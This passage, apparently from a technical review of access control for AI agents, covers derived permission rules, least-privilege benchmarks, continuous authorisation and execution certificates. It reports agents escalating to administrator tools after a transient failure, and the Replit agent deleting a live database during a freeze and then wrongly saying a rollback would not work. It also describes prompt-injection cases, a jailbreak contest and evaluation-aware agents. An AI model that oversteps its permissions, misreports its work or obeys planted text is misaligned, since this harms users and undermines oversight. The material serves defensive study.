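A company would benefit from using both administrators' rules and derived rules. The administrators' $500 cap still holds if a model misreads the request, and the derived rule stops the agent from going up to the cap when the request calls for less.

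### When a derived rule is wrong

A vague request can make a derived rule too broad or too narrow. If a user says "sort out my overdue bills", a model has to guess which payees and amounts to allow, and a cautious guess may prevent the agent from finishing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request may lead Progent to permit more than the task needs.

Rules are often too narrow because the request does not contain enough information. In PAuth, this happens when a user asks an agent to send a message to the third address in a contacts file. The server cannot work out the address from the request, so its rule matches no address and the server asks the user. The agent can avoid this interruption by looking up the address first and adding it to the request, highlighted for the user to confirm.

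*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed permissions can leave out access that a task needs while granting sensitive access that it doesn't. For example, a rule for fixing a failing build might let an agent write to the whole repository but not read the log that explains the failure, and counting the agent's permissions would not reveal either mistake.

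The more serious risk is that the model writing the rules has read an attacker's text. PAuth avoids this by giving that model only the signed request and the tool descriptions. As a result, PAuth cannot update the rules based on what the agent finds, which is why the contacts file is a problem.

Progent's model reads outside text when it updates a policy. The solver limits the damage by catching new permissions, but it does not check whether a narrowing is correct. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone because the agent has not yet looked up the user's name. If planted text leads the model to identify "eve" as the right recipient, the rule "post only to eve" is a narrowing by Progent's definition, so it takes effect without approval. The agent gains no new permission, since it could already message Eve, but it can now message only the wrong recipient.

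The breadth of the earlier policy therefore matters. If the first expansion had allowed only looking up the user's Slack name, a later rule permitting messages to Eve would have counted as an expansion, and someone could have refused it.

### Which tools agents choose for themselves

All of these limits work from outside the model. They would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. Yang and colleagues tested whether agents do this.

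One paper presents 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, coding and government. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three of the tools have low privileges and three have high privileges, so an agent never needs a high-privilege tool. Two language models checked that every tool could complete its task, and human reviewers then discarded unsuitable scenarios.

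The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. High-privilege tools work the first time. The agent has up to five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a violation if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first tried the normal enrolment tool and received a message that the service was momentarily unreachable and that it should retry. Instead of retrying, it used an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through without the usual constraints.

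The overall rates below are averages of the rates Yang and colleagues report for each type of excess privilege, weighted by the number of scenarios of each type.

| Model | Scenarios with a violation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
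| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

Models differ greatly, so agents don't inevitably behave this way. Failures made violations more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

Some of those 35 cases may seem forgivable, since a person might also look for another route after two tools had failed. But an agent that tries all three low-privilege tools once and then escalates is not counted as overreaching, even though retrying any of them would have worked. The tools were also simulated, and real tools seldom come in six interchangeable versions. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployed agent will overreach.

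General safety training did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, because a request to enrol a student is harmless and the agent has no reason to refuse it.

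Yang and colleagues also tried telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry at the same level before escalating. This instruction reduced violations, but it had less effect after tools started failing, when agents most needed it.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on 1,994 examples of good tool use, then used reinforcement learning, which gives a model higher scores for better behaviour. Completing a task with only low-privilege tools earned a base score of 1, and using a high-privilege tool too early earned −1. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 64.9% to 27.02%. After training, the rate was 39.71% for Qwen3-4B and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering. Scores on general tests changed little.

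The training and test scenarios did not overlap, but in both, a low-privilege tool failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned to expect this pattern. Even if the improvement carries over fully to real tools, a model that overreaches in a quarter of such cases still needs external limits.

### Showing the planner what privilege costs

An agent may choose a powerful tool because it can't see how the available tools differ in privilege. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving this information to the planner, the part of an agent that chooses its actions. They call their approach elastic least privilege, because an agent's authority stretches when a task needs more and then returns to a small baseline.

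The owner sets the agent's baseline permissions and an outer limit, called the envelope. Within the envelope, the agent can borrow extra permissions for a limited time, and each one uses part of a budget that gradually refills. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, however much of the budget remains. The component that issues credentials enforces all of this, so the limits still hold if the planner ignores the budget.

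The cost per minute of the extra permissions is:

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination already present, then s = 1/(1 − φ).

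Suppose the ceiling forbids an agent from combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. An agent working on a public GitHub repository has already read issues that anyone could have written, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to the public repository would raise φ to 2/3 and s to 3, so the two permissions together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

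The planner receives four kinds of information:

- how much each possible action would add to the cost
- how much it is paying for permissions it holds but isn't using
- which permissions it can give back early to stop paying for them
- why the issuer refused a request, and whether there is a cheaper alternative

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an agent fixing a failing build first pays for read access only. After six minutes it requests write access, uses it for six minutes and gives both permissions back. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Taking both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units.

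Parkinson and colleagues wrote this agent to behave well, in an example with made-up settings. They say it is an open question whether real planners would respond to costs. A planner might ignore the costs, or save so much of its budget that it fails to finish the job.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) addresses a simpler version of this question. It examines whether tool labels such as "Privilege: administer, 8/10" change which tool a planner calls, and whether they help more than an instruction to prefer least privilege. A fixed label carries much less information than a penalty that depends on what the agent already holds, so evidence about labels would only partly settle the case for elastic least privilege.

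### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate work. Under Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling, an agent that has read untrusted text and private code can no longer write to a public repository in that session. This stops an attacker from publishing the code, but it also prevents a programmer from having the agent move some private code to a public project. The owner would have to approve an exception or have a trusted process clean the material first.

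Asking the user avoids some wrongful refusals but creates more work. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, which suggests many people approve them out of habit. Progent asks less often, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions. But an agent that updates its policy many times in a long task could still interrupt the user repeatedly.

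Some harmful acts need no extra permission. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks from their tests because the attacker only persuades the agent to book a different legitimate hotel. The agent needs permission to book hotels, so no rule about tools will prevent this unless the user has already chosen the hotel. The researchers argue that such attacks are unrealistic in AgentDojo because someone who controls the hotel information could falsify it instead, but that would lead to the same bad booking for the user.

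Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a user asks an agent to find some news and email a summary to someone. If the news page links to a fraudulent site, the agent may include the link in the summary. Even if a rule limited the agent to one email to that one recipient, the link would still arrive in a message from someone the recipient trusts.

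## Taking account of risk and changing conditions

A permission can fit a task exactly and still be wrong to use at certain times. Suppose a company lets a maintenance agent restart one payment server and do nothing else. Restarting the server on a quiet night does little harm, but restarting it while engineers are investigating an outage could destroy evidence they need. The request is the same in both cases, and only the environment and risk state in the authorisation basis differ.

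Useful facts from outside the request include:

- an incident in progress, or a freeze during which nobody may change live systems
- the health of a device or service, such as a laptop with its security software switched off
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening far more files than it normally does
- data the agent has already read, because it could now leak that data

A freeze is easier to rely on than signs of unusual behaviour. A manager declares a freeze, so the decision point can read it as a yes or no, whereas unusual behaviour has to be inferred from logs, and the inference may be wrong.

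### Permission that lasts only while conditions hold

Conventional access control decides once, before access begins. Usage control, or UCON, extended the decision to the whole period of use. As Shajari summarises it, UCON introduced attributes that can change during use, obligations on the user, and policy decisions that continue throughout use. For example, a contractor might be allowed to keep a confidential design open only while a project is active. If the project ends at noon, the system closes the file then, even though the contractor was entitled to open it at eleven.

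This model fits agents a little awkwardly. A system can interrupt a file read partway through, but an agent's payment or deletion may finish too quickly to interrupt. The natural equivalent is to treat the agent's whole task as the use and re-evaluate the policy before each consequential act.

Re-evaluating an access decision is pointless without new information, and much of that information comes from other organisations' systems. For example, a payroll service cannot detect on its own that someone has stolen an employee's laptop. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), one of the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standards, gives services a common way to report security events to each other. Shajari notes that cooperating services can use these signals to reduce access. The payroll service still needs its own rule for responding to a report, because the common format does not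 specify a response.

### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which should have prevented any change to live systems.

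According to an account on SaaStr, his own site, Lemkin had warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. According to the same account, the agent had direct access to the production database, which holds the live data, and Lemkin had not realised that the preview and development versions of his app also used it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This reply is poor evidence of why it deleted the data, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour even if the account is false.

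The access arrangements are a better explanation of how the deletion was possible. The freeze was text in a conversation, which the model could fail to follow, and the agent's access to the database did not depend on it. To enforce the freeze, Replit could have stored it as a value that a decision point reads before every command, with a rule such as:

deny any write to production when freeze = on

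The agent might still have attempted the deletion, but the enforcement point would have blocked it. This would also depend on the agent being unable to change the value, since the agent could otherwise end the freeze itself.

Replit mostly chose other remedies. According to Fortune, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases applies least privilege and protects live data every day, not only during a freeze. But a person or agent must eventually release changes to production, and doing so requires the same permission that a freeze should suspend.

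### Permissions that can only shrink

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published in August 2026 by Cloudflare, a network and security vendor, proposes authorising every action against the task and everything the current run has done so far. It aims to leave the agent with fewer powers, so that there is less to judge.

Someone writes a template for each kind of task, such as reconciling two ledgers. When a run begins, the system sets a ceiling on its permissions. It keeps only the permissions that the template, the person responsible and the agent service have in common, and then applies the resource owner's policy.

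A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes permissions as the run goes on. The policy lists certain protected events, such as reading customer data, and the permissions that each one takes away. If Cₙ is the set of actions still open to the run after n protected events, then:

Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ

Progent uses the same relation to recognise a narrowing. It lets a person approve an expansion during a task, but under the ratchet nobody can approve one.

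Silverlock works through the example of an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night:

1. The run starts with a ten-minute ceiling. The agent may fetch a settlement report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact vendor support about certain exceptions, and post one summary to the finance team.
2. The agent fetches the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, does not yet show it to the model.
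3. The system removes access to the processor and to vendor support. Every enforcement point has to stop using the old permissions and acknowledge the new ones. If any of them fails to, the harness does not release the report.
4. The model receives the report and reads the ledgers. One ledger entry contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to do so. The harness refuses because the permission has gone, and the network separately blocks any direct connection to the same destination.

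The best part of the design is that the system removes the support permission before the model reads the report. Otherwise, an agent running several calls in parallel could send the data out before losing the permission.

The summary could also leak data if the agent could write anything in it. It therefore has a fixed format, with a status and some totals but no free text, and can go only to the finance channel. The data could still escape if somebody compromised that channel or the agent found a route that bypassed the checks.

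The ratchet is easy to inspect and test because it does not have to detect the planted text or infer what the agent intends. However, it removes the support permission in every run, including innocent ones. An agent would presumably find many genuine exceptions by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer contact support about them. To do so, it would need a newly authorised task in a fresh environment. Any protected data carried into that task keeps its classification unless an authorised step lowers it, so the new task may start with the same restriction.

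This approach also depends on correct labels. If the policy does not class a ledger as protected, an agent that reads it loses no permissions. Silverlock reduces this risk by starting a run in a restricted state, or refusing to start it, when the run's inputs are unclassified.

Authorisation is harder still when an agent serves several people. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. An agent in their shared channel reads the figures for Alice, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent answers from everything it has read, it could leak the figures, but limiting it to what both are allowed to see makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock describes this problem as unsolved and cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy-violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

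The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture without test results. Cloudflare would also benefit if customers ran these checks on its network, although the logic of the ratchet does not depend on who owns the network.

### A reasoning system behind the decision

A list of protected events will miss some risks. For example, an employee's agent might open a series of documents unrelated to the employee's job, with each access individually permitted. Google's design for such cases, described in *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), relies much more on judgement, adding an AI-driven reasoning engine to a baseline of fixed rules. The engine considers who is asking, what they are working on, what they have done recently and how sensitive the data is. It can allow the request, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get a manager's approval.

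Running a large model on every request would take too long, so AI does much of the work in advance, turning staff records, project assignments and document contents into attributes such as "works only on customers A, B and C". When a request arrives, the fast part of the engine applies detailed rules to these attributes. A slower part looks for patterns, such as somebody opening 500% more files than their colleagues, and adds its conclusions as attributes for later decisions. This keeps access quick, but the attributes may be out of date, for example if an employee changed projects that morning.

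Valente and Zalewski give the example of SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports. It tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older access model, BeyondCorp, would allow this because the agent and its user have valid identities and the request comes from an authorised machine.

Under Beyond Zero, the engine finds that the user works only on financial-services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. A fixed policy requires a relevant work assignment for data this sensitive, and the user has none. The user must then confirm that they wanted the agent to open the document, and must also get approval from the team that owns it.

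Asking the employee to confirm would expose an agent that was acting outside its task, but a dishonest employee would confirm anyway. Requiring the owning team's approval guards against a dishonest employee, provided the team reads the request properly.

If the user fails the challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system imposes a containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. A user can therefore lose access because of an agent's behaviour. For example, if planted text led an agent to attempt a series of forbidden reads, an innocent employee might be temporarily locked out.

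Google has published little evidence of how often the engine is right. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. They add that Google kept the fixed rules because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify in advance.

Silverlock rightly regards the two companies' designs as compatible. The ratchet could remove the most dangerous permissions after a protected read, so the reasoning engine would have fewer decisions to get wrong.

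### From evidence to authority

Neither design explains why an agent deserved its original permissions. A firm might let a trading agent act alone because the agent performed well in tests. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) keeps the permission tied to those tests. ACCA derives authority in three steps.

The system first selects the evidence that still counts. A test result e counts at time t only if:

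Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A result is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if current conditions match those it was meant to cover. A severe market disruption, for example, can leave a test report valid but no longer applicable.

The remaining evidence then supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely on its own". A claim loses its support when too little test evidence remains to justify trusting the agent, even if nobody has shown that the agent has become unsafe.

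Finally, the firm's policy turns the supported claims into effective authority, which covers permitted actions, spending limits, how independently the agent may act and when it needs approval. Effective authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the principal:

effective authority ≤ ceiling

Here "≤" means "no more permissive in any respect". New evidence can increase the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only the principal or another authorised process can raise the ceiling.

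In one test, Shajari changed the market conditions while keeping the model, prompt, tools and credentials the same. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order.

| Market | Epoch | Trading authority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | May place live orders alone, up to $10,000 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | May only propose simulated orders, up to $1,000, for human approval |
| Normal again | 3 | Earlier authority restored |

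Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, because the old evidence was about a different model. This is one way to handle an agent that keeps its identifier while its configuration changes.

Someone still has to choose how much risk to accept, because the same evidence can lead to different responses. Another test applied two policies to the same facts after conditions changed. The cautious policy ended live trading and set a limit of $1,000, while the more tolerant one kept live trading with a limit of $5,000.

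### Two counters for two kinds of change

The epoch in the table is a counter that goes up whenever the agent's effective authority shrinks, grows or is restored. Each approved order carries the epoch from the time of its approval, and an enforcement point refuses the order if that epoch is out of date.

Shajari illustrates this with an order approved under epoch 41 and queued for a worker program to send to the broker. Before the worker sends it, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch rises to 42. A worker that compares epochs refuses the order, which then needs a complete new authorisation under epoch 42, whereas a worker that treats everything in the queue as approved would send it. Nobody has edited the policy, so a system that checked only for policy changes would miss the reduced limit.

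Some changes affect a single order but not the agent's general permissions. Suppose an agent has a limit of $10,000 and the system approves an $8,000 order after the compliance department clears it. The department then withdraws its clearance. The agent's limit is still $10,000, so the epoch stays the same, but the order should not go ahead.

ACCA has a second counter, the basis version, for this purpose. It increases when a change requires the system to reconsider orders it has already approved, even though the agent's overall authority is the same. The firm chooses which changes count. Without this counter, an order could pass the epoch check after losing its clearance. The prototype has this gap because it does not implement the basis version.

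The example with epochs 41 and 42 is an illustration. In the test, Shajari approved an action under epoch 1, changed the conditions so that the epoch rose to 2, and then presented the old approval to a local gateway. The gateway rejected it and made no call to the simulated broker. The test did not use a queue or an outside broker, and it did not cover a change that arrives just after the check.

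Shajari designed both the system and the tests, and all the reported scenarios come from one simulated trading domain. They show that the prototype follows its rules in that domain, but they are not evidence that the rules prevent bad trades or would suit hospitals or cloud services.

### Noisy scores and thresholds

Market conditions in these tests were either normal or unfamiliar, but real signals are often scores that contain errors. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector flags 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it will flag 9 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged calls will be harmful.

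If every alarm blocks a call, the company loses 1,000 pieces of legitimate work a day. If every alarm goes to a person, that person starts approving calls out of habit, as users did with the Windows security prompts that Silverlock mentions. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful calls through.

A single threshold for every action is therefore a poor choice. A company could let a suspicious read continue with closer monitoring but hold a suspicious deletion until someone has reviewed it. Shajari would also let policy treat a minor anomaly as a reason to investigate, and reduce authority only if the anomaly persists or another source confirms it. A single severe, credible observation could justify acting immediately.

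Scores that hover around a threshold also cause problems. If a firm stops live trading whenever volatility exceeds 30%, and volatility moves between 29% and 31% all morning, the agent's authority will keep changing. Each change raises the epoch and cancels every queued order. The firm could instead use two thresholds, stopping live trading above 30% and resuming it only after an hour below 25%. Shajari suggests such delays, and making authority quicker to lose than to regain, but did not test either.

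### Signals that an attacker can influence

A risk signal is only useful if an attacker cannot easily control it. Silverlock points out that planted text can affect a system's estimate of an agent's intentions as well as the agent's actions. This matters for Beyond Zero because the records it can use include agents' prompts and plans. A plan that describes a data theft as a routine audit may look harmless to a model that reads it. Records from the harness and the network are better evidence because they show what the agent tried to do without relying on its explanation.

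An attacker can also forge, delay or suppress a signal. Shajari assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the policy, the counters or the enforcement points, and does not test attacks on the sources of evidence. The epoch offers no protection against an unreported change. If the volatility monitor fails without warning, the old authority remains in force and every check succeeds. Reducing authority when a report is missing is safer, although a broken monitor would then stop legitimate trading.

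An attacker who fakes a signal that can only remove permissions can disrupt work but gains no new power. Faking a signal is much more useful to an attacker if the signal can also relax a check. For example, Valente and Zalewski envisage skipping security-key touches for someone who appears at the usual time and place. That would be convenient for staff, but it would also give an attacker a reason to copy an employee's habits.

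Shajari raises the related problem that an agent that can tell when someone is evaluating it may behave well then and differently afterwards. The test result would be authentic, recent and apparently applicable but would still overstate how safely the agent behaves, and ACCA has no way to represent this.

### Changes that should not matter

Something is always changing, so a system that withdrew permission after every change would be useless. To avoid this, ACCA maps which evidence, claims and permissions depend on which facts. In one test, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard. Nothing depended on the theme, so the epoch stayed the same and an earlier approval remained valid.

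That was an easy case, and the map's accuracy depends on the people who draw it. If they leave out a real dependency, such as an agent's reliance on one price feed, the system will ignore a failure of that feed just as it ignored the dashboard.

A relevant change can also block actions it should not affect. The prototype has a single epoch for all of an agent's authority over a customer's account. If the agent loses permission to trade one kind of share, the epoch rises and the gateway also refuses a pending order for another kind. An agent with many pending orders may therefore have to ask for most of them again after a small change. Separate counters for each type of action would avoid this, but Shajari has not built them.

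The Agent Access Model reviews unnecessary refusals after they occur. If the same refusal keeps recurring and causes legitimate work to fail, the system can propose a wider template, which needs a policy owner's approval and applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns against widening a template merely because an action is often refused, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine.

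### Who may restore authority

The designs differ most in how an agent regains its permissions. Under the Trust Ratchet, the agent must start a newly authorised task, because even a person cannot lift the restriction on the current one. Under Beyond Zero, a user can remove some containments by passing a challenge, but others must be removed by the security team, who may first interview the user and their manager. In ACCA, authority can return automatically when conditions improve, as it did under epoch 3.

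Whether an agent should regain its authority automatically depends on why it lost it. Automatic recovery is reasonable after a market disruption if an independent monitor measures the market and the agent cannot influence the reading. It would be a mistake after signs that an attacker has taken control, because an attacker can easily behave normally for an hour. In that case, someone should find out what happened before restoring any authority.

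Only a person with authority over the live system should be able to end a freeze like Lemkin's, and the agent should have no part in that decision. Shajari allows an agent to request more authority, but not to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Restoring an agent's authority should also not revive its old approvals. An order approved under epoch 1 remains void under epoch 3, even if the limits are identical, because the epoch numbers do not match. Prices may have moved even if the market was disturbed for only a minute, and the agent can always submit the order again.

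## Recording the basis of a decision and checking it at execution

A gateway can refuse an order with an old epoch only if the order carries its epoch. Similarly, a system has to record the other facts behind a permission when it makes the decision if it needs to compare them with current conditions later, and the record must be in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The Sovereign Execution Broker, which He and Yu described in June 2026, is a detailed attempt to record the basis of a decision and check it at execution. A separate admission service acts as the decision point. It evaluates each change an agent proposes and signs a certificate if it allows the change. The broker, which is the enforcement point, later checks the certificate against current conditions and makes the change itself if every check succeeds.

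### The fields of a certificate

The certificate has nine fields. The table gives illustrative values for the agent that wants to open port 443 to the addresses 10.0.0.0/16.

| Field | Firewall example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for this contract |
| Contract | Operation (add an inbound rule), target (which firewall), parameters (port 443, 10.0.0.0/16), constraints and risk level |
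| Evidence | The state of the network at the time of the decision, with the subnet in service |
| Validity period | 10:00 to 10:10 |
| Policy version | 17 |
| Revocation epoch | 41 |
| Single-use number | A value that no other certificate has |
| Issuer | The admission service |
| Signature | The admission service's signature over everything above |

The certificate has no field identifying the agent that proposed the change or the person it was serving. An agent's request to the broker does include a caller, but the published rule for matching a request to a certificate does not use it. Under that rule, a second agent that obtained the certificate could use it to make the same change.

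*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in EBL-Core, its set of requirements for such records, by making the actor part of the action. The same firewall rule requested by another agent counts as a different action and needs its own decision.

### A standard form and a digest

Two programs can write the same action differently. For example, one might put the port before the address range and the other after it. A signature covers the exact characters, so this harmless difference would make a valid certificate look forged.

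The remedy is to put every record into a standard form before signing or comparing it. The broker's prototype sorts the fields alphabetically, removes optional spaces and writes special characters in one agreed way. A hash function can then turn the result into a digest, a short string that serves as a fingerprint:

digest = H(standard form of the action)

In practice, nobody can find two different actions with the same digest. If someone changes port 443 to port 22, the digest changes and the old permission no longer matches.

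A digest protects only the fields that go into it. If the standard form of a payment leaves out the transaction fee, an agent could raise the fee without changing the digest. For each kind of action, Wu and colleagues require a list of every field that can affect the outcome. They concede that any such list may miss some real-world effects.

Digests also keep records small, since the evidence for a decision may include long configuration files. However, a digest shows only whether the evidence has changed, and the broker must also judge whether the change matters. Somebody must therefore keep the original values, which an auditor will also need.

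### Why the record needs the final action

An agent's plan leaves choices open. A step such as "Give the new service network access" could become a rule for one port or for all of them, and approval of the plan would cover either. Wu and colleagues describe how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and how the final action can differ materially from the request.

EBL-Core therefore accepts an action only once every value that matters is fixed. In Wu and colleagues' example, a treasury department wants to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, to Alice, an approved recipient. Before asking for a decision, the agent's software must turn this into a single transfer of 7,500 USDC from a particular account to Alice, on a particular network, with a fee of at most 25 units. If the agent later replaces Alice with Bob, the digest no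 longer matches and the transfer fails.

The agent cannot even leave open a choice between two approved recipients. This is awkward when nobody can know a value in advance, but a fixed limit can sometimes be used instead. The exact fee, for example, may depend on conditions at the time, but "at most 25 units" is a fixed value that the decision point can evaluate. The broker is slightly more flexible, since a request can either match the contract exactly or satisfy constraints written into it.

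### Why the same inputs must give the same answer

Rerunning a decision is useful to an auditor only if the answer comes out the same, which *Before the Tool Call* ensures by limiting what a rule can do. Its software goes through these steps for every tool call:

1. Deny the call if the agent's passport is not active.
2. Deny it if the passport does not include the capability that the tool needs.
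3. Deny it if no policy exists for that capability.
4. Deny it if nobody has verified the agent's identity to the level that the policy requires.
5. Deny it if any rule in the policy forbids it, for example because a refund exceeds the limit.
6. Escalate it if it needs a person's approval, and otherwise allow it.

The rules can compare numbers and look up values in lists, but they cannot run loops or fetch outside data. A policy typically has three to eight rules. The median decision took 53 ms on the vendor's servers, excluding the customer's network delay. The escalation step was in the specification but not yet in the software.

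Hidden inputs are the main threat to consistency. Under EBL-Core, the program that makes the decision may not read a clock, call a network service or language model, or generate a random number on its own. Everything it needs, including the time, must be in the recorded inputs.

The sample passport in *Before the Tool Call* limits an agent to $5,000 per transfer and $25,000 per day. Whether a transfer meets the daily limit depends on how much the agent has already sent that day, so that total must also be an input to the decision. The current version evaluates each call separately, and the paper acknowledges that several small transfers could together exceed an overall limit. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

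EBL-Core also fixes the order in which software reports failures, because a request can fail several tests at once. Wu and colleagues saw the need for this when their decision and verification programs classified a request with an empty target differently, one as malformed and the other as outside the user's intention. The request would be refused either way, but an engineer investigating the refusal would have looked in different places depending on which reason was reported.

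A consistent rule can still be a bad one. APort, whose founder wrote *Before the Tool Call*, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, even though in multiple sessions participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate.

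The contest is good evidence that persuading a model does not change the decision of a separate rule checker. It is weak evidence that a useful policy can stop attackers, because the paper describes the strictest policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would also block the bank's legitimate transfers. Participants also chose which level to attack, so the two groups may have differed.

### Policy versions in practice

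To rerun a decision, an auditor needs the rules as they stood at the time. *Before the Tool Call* divides its rules into 21 policy packs, each with a name and version, such as "finance.payment.refund.v1". If an administrator edits version 1 in place, every earlier record that cites it no longer identifies the rules that were applied. EBL-Core therefore requires a new identifier whenever the meaning of the rules changes.

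Many companies already run their rules through a general policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent. Open Policy Agent can load rules as a bundle with a revision label and record that label in its decision log. Wu and colleagues would accept either engine, provided the software around it exposes the exact policies, inputs and results.

A new policy version can reach different servers at different times. The broker's prototype runs as three copies, each of which fetches the current policy version every five seconds and accepts only certificates with exactly that version. For a few seconds after an update, a copy that has the new version will reject old certificates, while a copy still using the old version will accept them and reject new ones. An agent could therefore receive different answers to the same request, depending on which copy handled it.

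Because EBL-Core requires an exact match, any policy change cancels every pending decision, even if someone has proved that the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade. Such a proof does not show that the new policy still allows a pending action, which may be the action that the change was meant to stop. The only way to find out is to evaluate the action again under the new policy.

When the rules take milliseconds to run, a system could automatically re-evaluate each pending request under the new policy and issue new certificates to those that pass. Collecting fresh evidence and human approvals would take more time and effort.

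Cancelling only the affected decisions requires knowing which decisions depend on which rules. Shajari's map of dependencies could show this, but if a link were missing, a bad permission would stay in force. A simpler compromise is to version smaller sets of rules. If a refund's record cites only the refund pack, a change to the file-reading rules need not cancel the refund decision. But the spending limits are in the agent's passport, so the record would also have to identify the passport's version.

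For routine changes, the best default seems to be to match the version of each pack and re-evaluate whatever no longer matches. In an emergency, when nobody has time to work out what a change affects, it is safer to cancel everything.

### The firewall request meets the eight checks

Suppose the admission service signs the certificate at 10:00, the subnet goes out of service at 10:04 and the agent asks the broker to open the port at 10:05. The broker has eight checks:

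| Check | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service signed this certificate and nobody has altered it | Pass |
| Match | The request has the certificate's identifier, single-use number, operation, target and parameters | Pass |
| Time | The request falls within the validity period | Pass |
| Policy | The certificate's policy version is the active one | Pass |
| Revocation | The certificate's epoch is the current one | Pass |
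| Live state | Conditions are close enough to those in the recorded evidence | **Fail** |
| Replay | The single-use number is unused | Would pass |
| Scope | The platform or the broker's own software can enforce every limit in the contract | Would pass |

Only the live-state check detects the problem. A system that verified just the signature and expiry time would have opened the port. The broker instead refuses, signs a record of the refusal and the reason for it, and can ask the agent to submit a new proposal.

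The live-state check compares the facts that matter to this contract:

distance(facts at decision, facts now) ≤ tolerance

He and Yu let the policy writer choose which facts to compare, how to measure the distance between them and how much difference to tolerate. With the tolerance set to zero, the prototype refused a request after any background change, even an edited description or label. This blocked 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Leaving labels out of the comparison would avoid many of these refusals, and the check would still detect a missing subnet.

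The check's reliability depends on which facts the broker looks up. He and Yu report that the prototype rejected all 1,000 test cases in which the subnet had changed. But the only Amazon Web Services (AWS) query they name for this check, DescribeSecurityGroups, returns firewall rules and does not list subnets. A company that copied the design would need to have the broker look up the subnet as well.

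The prototype also blocked all 1,000 cases in each of eight other scenarios, including altered requests, old epochs and malformed certificates. He and Yu built the system and chose the faults, so these results show that the checks work as designed against problems they anticipated.

### Why the broker holds the credential

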